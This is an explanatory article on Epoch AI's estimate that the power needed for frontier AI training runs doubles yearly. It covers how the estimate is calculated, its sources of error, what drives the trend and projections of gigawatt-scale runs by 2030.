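# Epoch AI's estimate that the power needed to train frontier AI models doubles every year

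## How Epoch AI estimates the power of one training run

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI models and the chips and data centers used to train them. In 2024 it published a short analysis titled "The power required to train frontier AI models is doubling annually". By mid-October of that year, a commenter in cheptsov's Hacker News thread *Notable AI Models* had listed the claim among the main findings on Epoch's site. Epoch has since extended its table of models to September 2025 and now estimates that the power required grows 2.1x a year. It counts a model as "frontier" if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

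Epoch gets the growth rate by fitting a line to its power estimates for individual models, so the rate depends on how it makes each estimate. It calculates how much power a data center would need to run the type and number of chips that the developer used, rather than relying on metered electricity use.

### Training, chips and megawatts

To train a model, computers feed it examples, compare its output with the correct answer, adjust its internal numbers slightly, and repeat. A training run is one continuous stretch of this process, lasting weeks or months. Nearly all of the work is simple arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The total for a run is its training compute. Recent frontier language models took around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about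 AI energy use*, a guide that Epoch updated in July 2026. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, this many operations would take about 400 million years. Developers finish in months by splitting the work among tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).

Power is the rate at which those chips use electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a run that draws 22 MW for 100 days uses about 53 gigawatt-hours, the same as a run that draws 44 MW for 50 days. A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a megawatt is enough for about a thousand.

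Epoch AI's claim is about power rather than energy. Power determines whether a developer can carry out the run at a given site, because the grid connection or generators there have to meet the full load at once. Energy determines the electricity bill, but an Epoch AI study attributed only 2–6% of the cost of developing frontier models to energy.

The estimates also cover one run at a time, so they leave out the power that a developer uses to answer users, run experiments and train abandoned models before a final run. Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times more compute on the experiments and abandoned models than on the final run.

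### The formula

The documentation for Epoch's model database, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, gives the calculation in one line:

Training power draw = PUE × server overhead × power per chip × number of chips

The last two terms give the power of the chips alone. For the power of a single chip, Epoch uses the manufacturer's thermal design power (TDP) rating. TDP is the amount of heat that a chip's cooling system is designed to manage, according to the glossary of *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper on which the US nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked with Epoch researchers. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so TDP approximates the most power the chip can sustain under heavy load, though brief peaks can go higher. Nvidia's H100, the chip used in most of the large runs of 2024 and early 2025, has a TDP of 700 W.

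Training chips usually sit in servers, commonly eight to a server, along with ordinary processors that coordinate them, memory, storage, networking hardware and fans. Epoch uses a server overhead factor to account for the power these other parts draw. It bases the factor on one product, Nvidia's DGX H100 server. Nvidia rates the whole server at 10.2 kW, of which the chips account for 8 × 700 W = 5.6 kW. Dividing 10.2 by 5.6 gives 1.82. Epoch applies this factor to every run that used more than one chip, whatever the year or manufacturer, and a factor of 1 to runs on a single chip.

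In May 2025, Epoch checked its use of one server to represent all hardware. It averaged the overhead of the various kinds of hardware in its database, weighting each by the number of notable models trained on it, and got 1.79.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the power a whole facility consumes to the power that reaches its computing equipment. The difference goes to cooling, lighting and losses in power distribution. A PUE of 1, the minimum, would mean that all the power reaches the computing equipment. Epoch assumes a PUE based on the model's publication date rather than looking up the figure for the particular building. The assumed value is 1.23 up to 2008, then falls smoothly by about 0.8% a year to 1.08 in 2025, following the efficiency figures that Google discloses for its own data centers. For a model published in 2024, it is about 1.09.

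For a recent model, the two overhead factors multiply to 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 1.97, so Epoch's estimate is about twice the rated power of the chips.

### Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, at the time its largest language model, in July 2024, and disclosed that it had trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s. With that, every term in the formula has a value:

- chips: 16,384 × 700 W ≈ 11.5 MW
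- servers: 11.5 MW × 1.82 ≈ 20.9 MW
- facility: 20.9 MW × 1.09 ≈ 22.7 MW

Epoch AI lists 22 MW in its table. The difference is too small to matter, and a chip count rounded to 16,000 or a slightly smaller overhead factor would explain it.

Epoch's table gives 110 MW for Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. That is five times the figure for Llama 3.1. The table lists no chip counts, but one can estimate the number for Grok 3 by working backwards from its power. Each H100, with its share of the server and the building, uses 700 W × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 1,376 W, and 110 MW divided by that is about 80,000 chips. Because the table rounds its entries, the implied number could be anywhere from 76,000 to 84,000.

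EPRI's paper, which had two Epoch researchers as its principal investigators, lists more chips for the same model, at least 100,000 H100s, in a Memphis data center called Colossus with a peak capacity of 150 MW. Most of the 40 MW gap between the two power figures comes from the chip count. Using 100,000 chips in Epoch's formula raises the result from 110 MW to 138 MW. The remaining 12 MW comes from a higher overhead, because EPRI allows about 1,500 W per H100 in large clusters, which have more equipment outside the servers.

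It is hard to say which of the two figures is closer to the truth for the run itself. The EPRI figure is the capacity of a building, and a run may not use the whole building the whole time. But xAI has stressed the 100,000 GPUs in its public statements, and I would expect a company in a hurry to finish a model to use all the GPUs it had.

[Correction to the paragraph above: delete its last sentence. I had no source for what xAI's public statements stress, and the first person does not belong here. It should read: "EPRI does, however, tie the figure of at least 100,000 chips to the training of Grok 3 itself."]

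The chip count matters so much because estimated power rises in proportion to it: 25% more chips means 25% more power. xAI later doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips, and EPRI could not establish how many were running when the company trained its next model, Grok 4. Under Epoch's formula, that run needed 138 MW if xAI used half the chips and 275 MW if it used all of them.

### Rated power and measured power

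Servers rarely draw the maximum power their manufacturer lists. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power drawn by a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They trained an image classifier on it twice, once with small batches of images and once with large ones, and then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about pictures. As a control, they ran a stress test that pushed the GPUs, CPUs and memory as hard as possible.

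The server drew 1.86 kW when idle. The image classifier drew a median of 4.68 kW with small batches and 6.26 kW with large ones. The language model kept the chips 93% busy and drew 7.92 kW, with a maximum of about 8.4 kW. Even the stress test peaked at 8.48 kW, below the server's 10.2 kW rating.

This test used a single server, so it could not capture the traffic between machines in a large run. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) added benchmark data from a commercial operator that had trained models across several H100 servers. Even the heaviest workloads averaged no more than 76% of the servers' rated power, and estimates that relied on the rating were off by 27–37%. Benchmark runs are much smaller and shorter than months of training on 16,000 chips, but both studies found that servers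 draw less than their rated power.

Llama 3.1's chips would fill 2,048 servers. At 8.4 kW per server and the same PUE, the facility would draw about 19 MW instead of 23 MW. Epoch's figure is therefore a better estimate of the capacity a developer has to secure than of the power the facility would actually draw. Latif and colleagues mention that Brookhaven, for example, sized the power supply to its racks by the manufacturer's rating, plus a margin.

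### How much goes to the chips

A second error has the opposite effect. In December 2025 Epoch AI published a breakdown of power use in frontier data centers at peak operation, based on specifications for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. This breakdown includes three overhead factors, while the training formula includes only two.

| | Training formula, 2025 | December 2025 breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, relative to chips | 1.82 | 1.53 |
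| All computing equipment, relative to servers | not included | 1.14 |
| Whole facility, relative to computing equipment | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Total multiplier | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Chips' share of facility power | 51% | 41% |

The extra factor of 1.14 covers the machines that manage the cluster and the switches between servers. The higher total comes entirely from PUE, since 1.53 × 1.14 is about 1.74, slightly less than 1.82. The training formula uses a yearly average PUE from an unusually efficient company, while the breakdown uses the PUE at maximum load, which is the relevant number for a grid connection. Epoch AI obtained this peak figure by averaging 1.44 from the Uptime Institute and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It rounds the multiplier to 2.5 when it estimates the power capacity of AI data centers in general.

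With a multiplier of 2.44, 100,000 H100s would need 171 MW, more than the reported capacity of Colossus, so the newer multiplier probably does not apply to the older chips. Epoch warns that real facilities will differ from the reference designs, and that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

### Missing chip counts

Both of those errors are small compared with the error from not knowing how many chips a developer used. Epoch gives a power figure only when it knows the type and quantity of hardware, and 211 of the more than 1,000 notable models in its database have one. Even then, the hardware information is sometimes uncertain. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 19 MW, although its documentation says its information about that model's hardware comes from secondhand reporting. It currently lists Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 18 MW, but gave 35 MW in its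 earlier cost study. Epoch attaches confidence labels to its estimates of compute, model size and dataset size, but not to its estimates of power.

Latif and colleagues observe that companies have released less about their hardware and metered energy as AI has become a commercial product. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg tracks the highest value in Epoch's database. In August 2026, a year and a half after Grok 3, that value was still just over 100 MW. Missing data seems a more likely explanation than a halt in growth, because xAI had doubled its Memphis site by mid-2025.

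### What the errors do to a growth rate

An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. Suppose the estimates for three models, a year apart, are 10, 21 and 44 MW, each 20% above the metered draw. The corrected values are about 8.3, 17.5 and 36.7 MW, and each is still about 2.1 times the one before. On a logarithmic scale, where steady growth is a straight line, such an error moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

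An error that changes over time biases the estimated growth rate, but only slightly if the change is spread over many years. If the correct multiplier had risen by 24% over a decade, which is the difference between 1.97 and 2.44, a measured growth rate of 2.1x a year would correspond to a true rate of about 2.15x.

Missing models could distort the estimate more. If the developers with the largest clusters have stopped publishing chip counts, the recent data points come from smaller runs, and the fitted growth rate will be too low.

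## How the yearly doubling was measured and what drives it

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate from the 211 models that have a power figure. It keeps the frontier models (the top ten by compute at release) from 2010 onward, which it says leaves 45, and runs a linear regression of the logarithm of power on release date. This gives growth of 2.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9x to 2.2x.

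### From a slope to a yearly factor

The fitted line has the form

log<sub>10</sub>(power) = a + b × date

where the date is in years. Each year adds b to the logarithm, which multiplies power by 10<sup>b</sup>. A slope of 0.32 therefore means growth of 10<sup>0.32</sup> ≈ 2.1x a year, or a doubling every 11 months. At the two ends of the interval, power doubles every 13 months or every 10.5 months.

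The trend line is fitted to the logarithm of power, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for a small power draw as for a large one. Without logarithms, Grok 3's 110 MW would dominate the fit, because the earliest models in the data needed less than 2 kW. The confidence interval comes from the standard error of the slope, which depends on how widely the models scatter around the line and how many years they span.

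Epoch ranks models by compute rather than by power, the quantity it wants to measure, and the two rankings can differ a lot. The table lists DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero at 2.7 MW in December 2017, more than any frontier model before GPT-3, but the run used too little compute to reach the top ten. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even compute estimates labeled "confident" may be off by a factor of three, so some models near the cutoff may be wrongly included or excluded.

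Moving the cutoff makes little difference, as Epoch AI shows by repeating the fit for other groups:

| Models included | Number | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 by compute | 29 | 2.2x | 1.9–2.4x |
| Top 10 | 45 | 2.0x | 1.7–2.4x |
| Top 20 | 79 | 2.1x | 1.9–2.4x |
| All notable models | 175 | 1.8x | 1.6–2.1x |

Growth is somewhat slower among all notable models, probably because many of them are academic projects that still run on one chip or one server. That group also includes fine-tuned models such as Flan-PaLM, which is Google's PaLM with a short round of extra training. PaLM is listed at 2.0 MW and Flan-PaLM at 0.17 MW, but both have the same compute figure, so Flan-PaLM's entry seems to combine the compute for all of its training with the power for the extra training alone. Epoch appears to leave such models out of the frontier group, although Flan-PaLM's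 compute would qualify it.

### Problems in the published data

The headline result is growth of 2.1x a year, with an interval of 1.9x to 2.2x, while the top-10 row shows 2.0x, with an interval more than twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. The two should be the same fit, since both describe 45 models chosen by the same rule.

Most likely, Epoch updated the headline and the data but left the model counts and the comparison of cutoffs from an earlier version. The data table on the same page has more than 400 rows, not 211. Its first 61 rows run in date order from April 2011 to April 2025 and include GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 3. The dates then start again in 2011, with smaller or fine-tuned models. The first 61 rows are almost certainly the frontier models, which is 16 more than the text states.

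An ordinary least-squares fit to those 61 rows, using the table's rounded figures, gives growth of 2.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.3x. EPRI published the same numbers in August 2025 for the top ten models over the previous 15 years. The fit therefore supports the headline figure, though the description beside it seems out of date.

One of the 61 entries is clearly wrong. Megatron-LM 1.2B, a language model Nvidia released in 2019, is listed with a power of 570 W and training compute of 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That power is roughly enough for one chip and its share of the server. Nvidia's main training chip that year, the V100, peaked at about 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision, and large runs typically achieve 30–40% of a chip's peak. At 30%, one V100 would have needed about nine years to do the listed compute. Either the power or the compute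 must belong to a different run.

The error hardly affects the growth rate, because Megatron-LM 1.2B falls near the middle of the period, where an outlier lowers the whole fitted line without changing its slope much. Removing the model leaves the estimate at 2.1x per year, even though it accounts for over 40% of the squared scatter around the line.

The early entries matter more, because points at the ends of the date range have the most influence on the slope. Four of the five oldest come from one Swiss laboratory, IDSIA, and have the same power figure of 1,900 W. They probably describe much the same hardware, but the regression treats them as four independent observations, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. A fit that starts in 2018 and omits the faulty Megatron entry gives growth of 2.4x a year, with an interval of 2.1x to 2.7x. Growth may have been faster since 2018 than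 over the full 14 years, although the two intervals overlap.

The fitted line is also well below the largest runs. In February 2025 it passes through about 14 MW, while Grok 3 needed 110 MW. The 2.1x yearly growth rate is for a typical large model with published hardware, and a forecast for the largest run needs to start from a point above the line.

### Models that are missing

The newest frontier models in the table are Grok 3, from February 2025, and the April 2025 preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 43 MW. The table continues to September 2025, but the later models are much smaller. Poleg's tracker suggests that no larger run had been added to the database by August 2026. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page with entries up to September 2026, describes the annual doubling "as of 2025".

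Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These totals aren't enough to calculate power, which depends on how many chips ran at once. The run would have lasted 102 days at an average of 126 MW on 100,000 chips, or half as long at 252 MW on 200,000 chips.

Gaps were also common before 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025, and only six of them have a power figure in Epoch's table. The table includes no Anthropic model and no OpenAI model after GPT-4.

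With so few recent points, it is tempting to compare famous models directly. The answer then depends heavily on which ones:

| Comparison | Power | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4.8 to 19 MW | 1.6x |
| GPT-4 to Grok 3 (February 2025) | 19 to 110 MW | 2.5x |
| GPT-3 to Grok 3 | 4.8 to 110 MW | 1.9x |

GPT-3 needed more than ten times as much power as the fitted trend predicts for its date in 2020, so growth measured from it looks slow. A growth rate calculated from only two models is also fully exposed to errors in either model's power estimate. If Grok 3 used 100,000 chips and needed 138 MW, growth since GPT-4 was 2.8x a year instead of 2.5x. The same correction would barely change the growth rate from the regression on 61 models.

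### Measuring supercomputers instead of models

Developers can hide what hardware they used to train a model more easily than they can hide a large building full of chips. Pilz and colleagues therefore searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists for AI supercomputers. They define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found about 500 that started operating between 2019 and early 2025.

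The growth rates are based on the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit performance when they first became operational. The power these systems required grew 2.0x a year. The paper's appendix gives a more precise figure of 1.95x, with a 90% interval of 1.77x to 2.15x, though the caption of its power chart gives a wider interval of 1.6x to 2.2x. In a later web version, Epoch AI used 60 systems and a lower server overhead and found growth of 1.9x a year (1.7x to 2.1x).

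Companies carry out nearly all the largest training runs, so the machines they own are the closest comparison with frontier training runs. Power for the leading company-owned systems grew 2.16x a year, slightly faster than Epoch's figure for models. Leading government and university machines have grown more slowly in performance, so including them probably lowers the overall power trend.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The data include about 43% of Meta's H100s, but less than 4% of Google's own chips and none of Apple's. The main concern for the growth rate is whether coverage of the largest machines has changed over time. The dataset has a confirmed or plausible match for about half of the 25 largest training runs, which is better than its overall coverage but still leaves out many relevant sites.

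The check is also only partly independent. Three of the paper's four authors list Epoch as an affiliation, and Epoch's model database was one of the paper's sources. Owners reported the power of only 15% of the systems. For the rest, the authors estimated it by multiplying the chips' rated power by overhead factors, much as Epoch does for models.

Epoch AI tested this shared method on machines that had both a reported and a calculated power. Comparing the two on a logarithmic scale gave a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.009. A slope that close to 1 means that the formula doesn't increasingly overstate or understate power as machines get larger, an error that would distort the growth rate.

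Supercomputer capacity could grow faster than the training runs it supports, so Pilz and colleagues compared the two. The performance of the largest company machines grew 3.0x a year, and the performance that the largest known runs required grew 3.4x a year, a difference that was not statistically significant. Throughout the period, the largest machines had about ten times the performance that the largest known runs needed, which left plenty of capacity for other work.

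### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Training compute has grown about 4x a year, roughly twice as fast as power. The relationship between them is simple:

power = training compute ÷ (operations per second per watt × length of run)

A developer can increase compute without drawing more power by using chips that do more work per watt or by running them for longer. Between GPT-3 and Grok 3, compute rose about 1,100-fold while power rose 23-fold. More efficient chips and longer training runs account for the remaining factor of about 49.

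Epoch AI splits the difference into three parts. Hardware efficiency, meaning operations per watt at a fixed precision, improved 12x in ten years. Lower precision added another 8x. Training once mostly used numbers stored in 32 bits, moved to 16 bits in the late 2010s and has partly moved to 8. Shorter numbers carry fewer digits, but a chip can process more of them per second for the same power. Finally, training runs became 4x longer. Epoch attaches the ten-year period only to the first figure, but if it applies to all three, the yearly rates are:

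| Factor | Over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | 12x | 1.28x |
| Lower precision | 8x | 1.23x |
| Longer runs | 4x | 1.15x |
| Combined | 384x | 1.81x |

Dividing compute growth of 4x by 1.81 gives power growth of 2.2x a year, close to the measured rate.

The calculation agrees with the regression less closely than it appears to, because both parts of the calculation are uncertain. In EPRI's paper, frontier compute grew 6.7x a year before 2018 and 4.2x a year afterwards. Epoch AI found growth of 5.3x a year for frontier models from 2010 to May 2024. Dividing 5.3 by 1.81 would predict power growth of 2.9x a year, far above the regression's estimate.

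Using the same models for both trends avoids comparing different periods. Across the 61 frontier models, compute grew about 4.8x a year and power 2.1x, so compute per watt rose about 2.2x a year. That is more than the 1.81x a year from the three factors combined.

Longer runs may explain part of the gap. A fourfold increase in run length over a decade is 15% a year, but EPRI reports growth of 26% a year since 2010 among notable models and about 50% a year since 2018 among frontier models. Replacing 15% with 26% raises the combined factor to 2.0x. EPRI's own calculation, which has no separate term for precision, divides compute growth of 4x by 1.26 for longer runs and 1.4 for more efficient chips to get power growth of 2.27x. With the 50% figure for run length, the result would be 1.9x.

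### More chips or hungrier chips

Epoch AI attributes the growth in power mainly to the number of GPUs and says that power per GPU is rising "at only a few percent per year". The rated power of Nvidia's leading chips has risen much faster. It went from 300 W for the V100 in 2017 to 700 W for the H100 in 2022, an increase of about 18% a year. The B200, which first shipped two years after the H100, is rated at 1,000 W, an increase of another 20% a year. The B200 is still more efficient than the H100, with 127% more performance for 43% more power, according to EPRI.

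The supercomputer data support the same conclusion. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6x a year while power grew 1.95x, which implies that power per chip, including overhead, rose about 22% a year. The lower figure doesn't fit the hardware in the largest recent clusters, though it may describe a wider range of chips over a longer period.

The estimate of how fast power per chip is rising doesn't affect Epoch's figure of 2.1x yearly growth in training power, since Epoch uses each chip's own rating. It does affect the implied growth in the number of chips. If power per chip rises 20% a year, 2.1x power growth requires 1.75x as many chips each year, close to the 1.8x that Pilz and colleagues measured for company-owned systems.

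## Extending the trend to gigawatt training runs by 2030

Doubling every year from Grok 3's 110 MW in February 2025 gives 220 MW in February 2026, 1 GW in about April 2028 and 3.5 GW in February 2030.

Epoch's confidence interval for past growth in power is 1.9x to 2.2x a year. Over five years, power would grow 25-fold at the lower rate and 52-fold at the higher one. So even if the trend continues unchanged, the largest training run in early 2030 could need anything from 2.7 to 5.7 GW.

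### The forecast by EPRI and Epoch

In August 2025 EPRI published a forecast to 2030 that it had prepared with Epoch. Instead of extending the power trend directly, the researchers forecast the three quantities that determine it:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run-length growth)

For training compute, Epoch AI used the growth rate among frontier models since 2018, which is 4.2x a year with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. It saw no strong reason to expect a change before 2030. Compute had kept growing while the field moved from image recognition to language models, and while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year.

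The low assumption for efficiency is that operations per watt will improve 33% a year. This is the average of two historical estimates, 40% for nine widely used AI chips and 26% for a broader set of 47 graphics processors. The high assumption, 52% a year, adds one further doubling, spread over five years, from a switch to 8-bit training. EPRI warns that developers may not get the full doubling, because 8-bit numbers can make training less effective and chips may run further below their peak.

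Run length is the only factor whose trend they expected to change. It had been growing 26–50% a year, and they assumed its growth would slow to 10–20%. At 15% a year, a run that takes 100 days in 2025 would take about 200 days in 2030.

With middle values for all three, power grows 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6x a year. The most extreme combinations give 2.0x and 3.3x, but they require all three factors to be at the ends of their ranges. To allow for this, the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and calculates the growth rate. The median was 2.6x, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x.

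Most of that spread comes from compute, which accounts for about four-fifths of the variance if all three ranges are treated as 90% intervals. The efficiency range may be too narrow, since EPRI describes 33% and 52% as plausible scenarios, not bounds.

The median is higher than the historical rate mainly because of the assumption about run length. If runs kept getting 26% longer each year, the same calculation would give 2.3x, or 2.0x if they got 50% longer each year.

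### The starting point

Extending the trend to 2030 also requires a starting value. The researchers fitted a line to the training power of models that ranked among the five largest by compute at release, and found that it grew 2.2x a year. The largest runs lie well above this line, so the researchers raised it by 0.84 standard deviations of the scatter around it, which puts it above about 80% of the models if the scatter follows a bell curve. The raised line reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025.

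EPRI's main text gives the baseline as "around 100 MW", but the published results fit 80 MW better. If power grows 2.2x to 2.9x a year, 80 MW becomes 0.9–2.0 GW after three years, at the start of 2028, which the paper rounds to 1–2 GW. After five years, at the start of 2030, it reaches 4.1–16.4 GW, close to the paper's 4–16 GW. Starting from 100 MW would have given 5–21 GW for 2030.

The table shows the power needed after five years of growth from 80 MW, from Epoch's figure for Grok 3, and from the 150 MW capacity of Colossus.

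| Growth per year | From 80 MW | From 110 MW | From 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 2.0 GW | 2.7 GW | 3.7 GW |
| 2.0x | 2.6 GW | 3.5 GW | 4.8 GW |
| 2.2x | 4.1 GW | 5.7 GW | 7.7 GW |
| 2.6x | 9.5 GW | 13 GW | 18 GW |
| 2.9x | 16 GW | 23 GW | 31 GW |

The growth rate affects these dates more than the starting power does. Starting from 110 MW instead of 80 MW brings each date forward by only four or five months.

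The forecast implies that the largest training run in late 2026 will need about 350 to 600 MW. Doubling Grok 3's power requirement every year gives about 380 MW. No run with published hardware comes close to either figure, but developers have published so little since early 2025 that this is weak evidence against the forecast.

The trend is based on models' release dates, but developers need the power months earlier, during training. Training a model for release at the start of 2030 would use gigawatts of power during 2029.

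### How long a run can usefully last

Many recent frontier runs took about 100 days. EPRI lists 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, 90 for Llama 3.1 405B and perhaps 120 for Grok 3. Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run among recent large models, at 180 days.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out why runs cannot keep getting longer. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the effective compute from a run of L years is proportional to

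L × e<sup>−gL</sup>

The first term is the time spent training, and the second is the penalty for starting with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g. With g = 0.281 for improvements in chip performance per dollar, the best length is 3.6 years. Adding 0.541 for better algorithms shortens it to 1.2 years, or 14 to 15 months, which is the limit EPRI cites. A longer run will achieve less than one that starts later and finishes on the same day.

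Newer estimates are lower because algorithms have improved faster than the 2022 calculation assumed. Epoch AI later used yearly gains of 3x from algorithms and 1.35x from hardware, which give g ≈ 1.40 and a limit of 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). It found that run lengths for frontier language models had grown 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added to their original model a case in which budgets also rise and the developer installs new chips during the run. The limit in that case is 10.2 months with their older growth rates.

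The formula also implies that a run half the optimal length still delivers 82% of the maximum effective compute. If the optimum is 8.6 months, that shorter run would take about 130 days, only slightly longer than Grok 3's. Companies racing to release models may therefore stop lengthening their runs well before the theoretical limit. If run length stopped growing and compute still grew 4.2x a year, power would have to grow about 3.0x a year.

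### Shorter runs may mean less compute

However, compute probably would not keep growing 4.2x, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs. When runs stop getting longer, power will grow faster only if developers compensate by building clusters faster, rather than accepting slower growth in compute.

If run length grew 50% a year while compute grew 4.2x, cluster performance must have grown 2.8x. Suppose cluster performance keeps growing at that pace while run-length growth falls to 15%. Compute growth then slows to 3.2x a year. With efficiency improving 42% a year, power still grows 2.0x a year, so the slowdown in run length does not affect it.

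EPRI raises this objection itself, and extends it to efficiency. A developer with better chips might do more computing with the same power instead of using less, especially if power limits the size of its runs. The paper defends the method on the grounds that compute growth has been unusually stable, perhaps for technical reasons. To use more compute well, a developer also needs a larger model, more data and preliminary experiments at scale, so better chips alone may not speed up that growth.

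The researchers also responded by publishing a separate projection, the "historical baseline", which extends the 2.2x annual growth in power since 2018 without assuming anything about its causes. It reaches about 4 GW in 2030. Epoch AI notes that plans for multi-gigawatt data centers are consistent with the lower end of the 4–16 GW range.

The baseline deserves more weight than its position at the bottom of the range suggests. Its growth rate matches the 10th percentile of the simulation, so the main forecast implies only about a one-in-ten chance that power will grow more slowly than it has since 2018. Yet EPRI's own cross-check, based on AI supercomputers, found growth of 1.88x to 1.95x a year, which would take power from 80 MW to about 2 GW.

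### Whether training compute is still growing as fast

The forecast depends heavily on compute growth, which also compounds. If compute grew 3x a year instead of 4.2x and the other assumptions stayed the same, power would grow 1.8x a year and reach 1.7 GW in 2030. At 5x, power would reach about 21 GW.

In November 2026 Epoch AI still put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year. But this rate is an average since 2020, so it reacts slowly to recent changes. The largest known run in mid-2026 was still Grok 4, released a year earlier, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. One more year of growth at 4.2x would have produced a run of about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

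The clearest sign of a slowdown was that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, if GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP just for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of mostly human-written data. That much compute would have required about 275 MW with Grok 3's chips and run length.

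Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to progress in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. New techniques for teaching models to reason let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one given $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it didn't have time for the additional experiments and specialized data this would have required.

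Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because developers were expanding post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large share of total training compute. Further growth would then require larger runs again. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training was also rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so its need for power could keep growing even while its largest run did not.

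Some evidence from 2026 is consistent with a recovery. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. More compute lowers the loss, but so do better algorithms and data, so we can't tell from the loss how large the training runs were.

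The pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and caught up using the chips and research it had accumulated. That would fit a return to larger runs, but it is one outsider's guess. The evidence supports growth of 4–5x a year up to early 2025, and the rate since then is uncertain.

### Cost, construction and power supply

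Cost could also limit the size of training runs. EPRI cites growth of 2.4x a year in the cost of training frontier models, while Epoch AI gives 3.5x. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. Five more years of growth at 2.4x would raise the cost of one run to about $40 billion, and at 3.5x to more than $260 billion. EPRI concludes that compute growth of 4x a year will almost certainly have to slow by the 2030s.

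Construction time could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying it. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a very large data center takes one to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors are likely to wait for results from one step before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay investment decisions. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

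The argument applies directly to a company's total compute and only indirectly to its largest training run. Epoch AI thinks developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. That share can't keep growing indefinitely, so this effect could alter the forecast most at the end of the decade.

The researchers estimated how much power developers would want but did not model in detail whether it could be supplied. EPRI says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs are feasible by 2030. A 16 GW run would take more than 1% of total US generating capacity, and all US data centers used an average of about 20 GW in 2023. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky, so a run at the median forecast of 9.5 GW would need more than one plant of that size.

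### Other projections

Several other projections for the largest runs or machines also reach gigawatts:

| Projection | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling from Grok 3 | 3.5 GW | February 2030 |
| EPRI, historical baseline | 4 GW | 2030 |
| EPRI, main forecast | 4–16 GW | 2030 |
| Epoch's 2024 study of AI scaling | Over 5 GW | 2030 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 9 GW | June 2030 |
| Ostrovsky | 10 GW | End of the decade |
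| Anthropic | 5 GW | 2027 |

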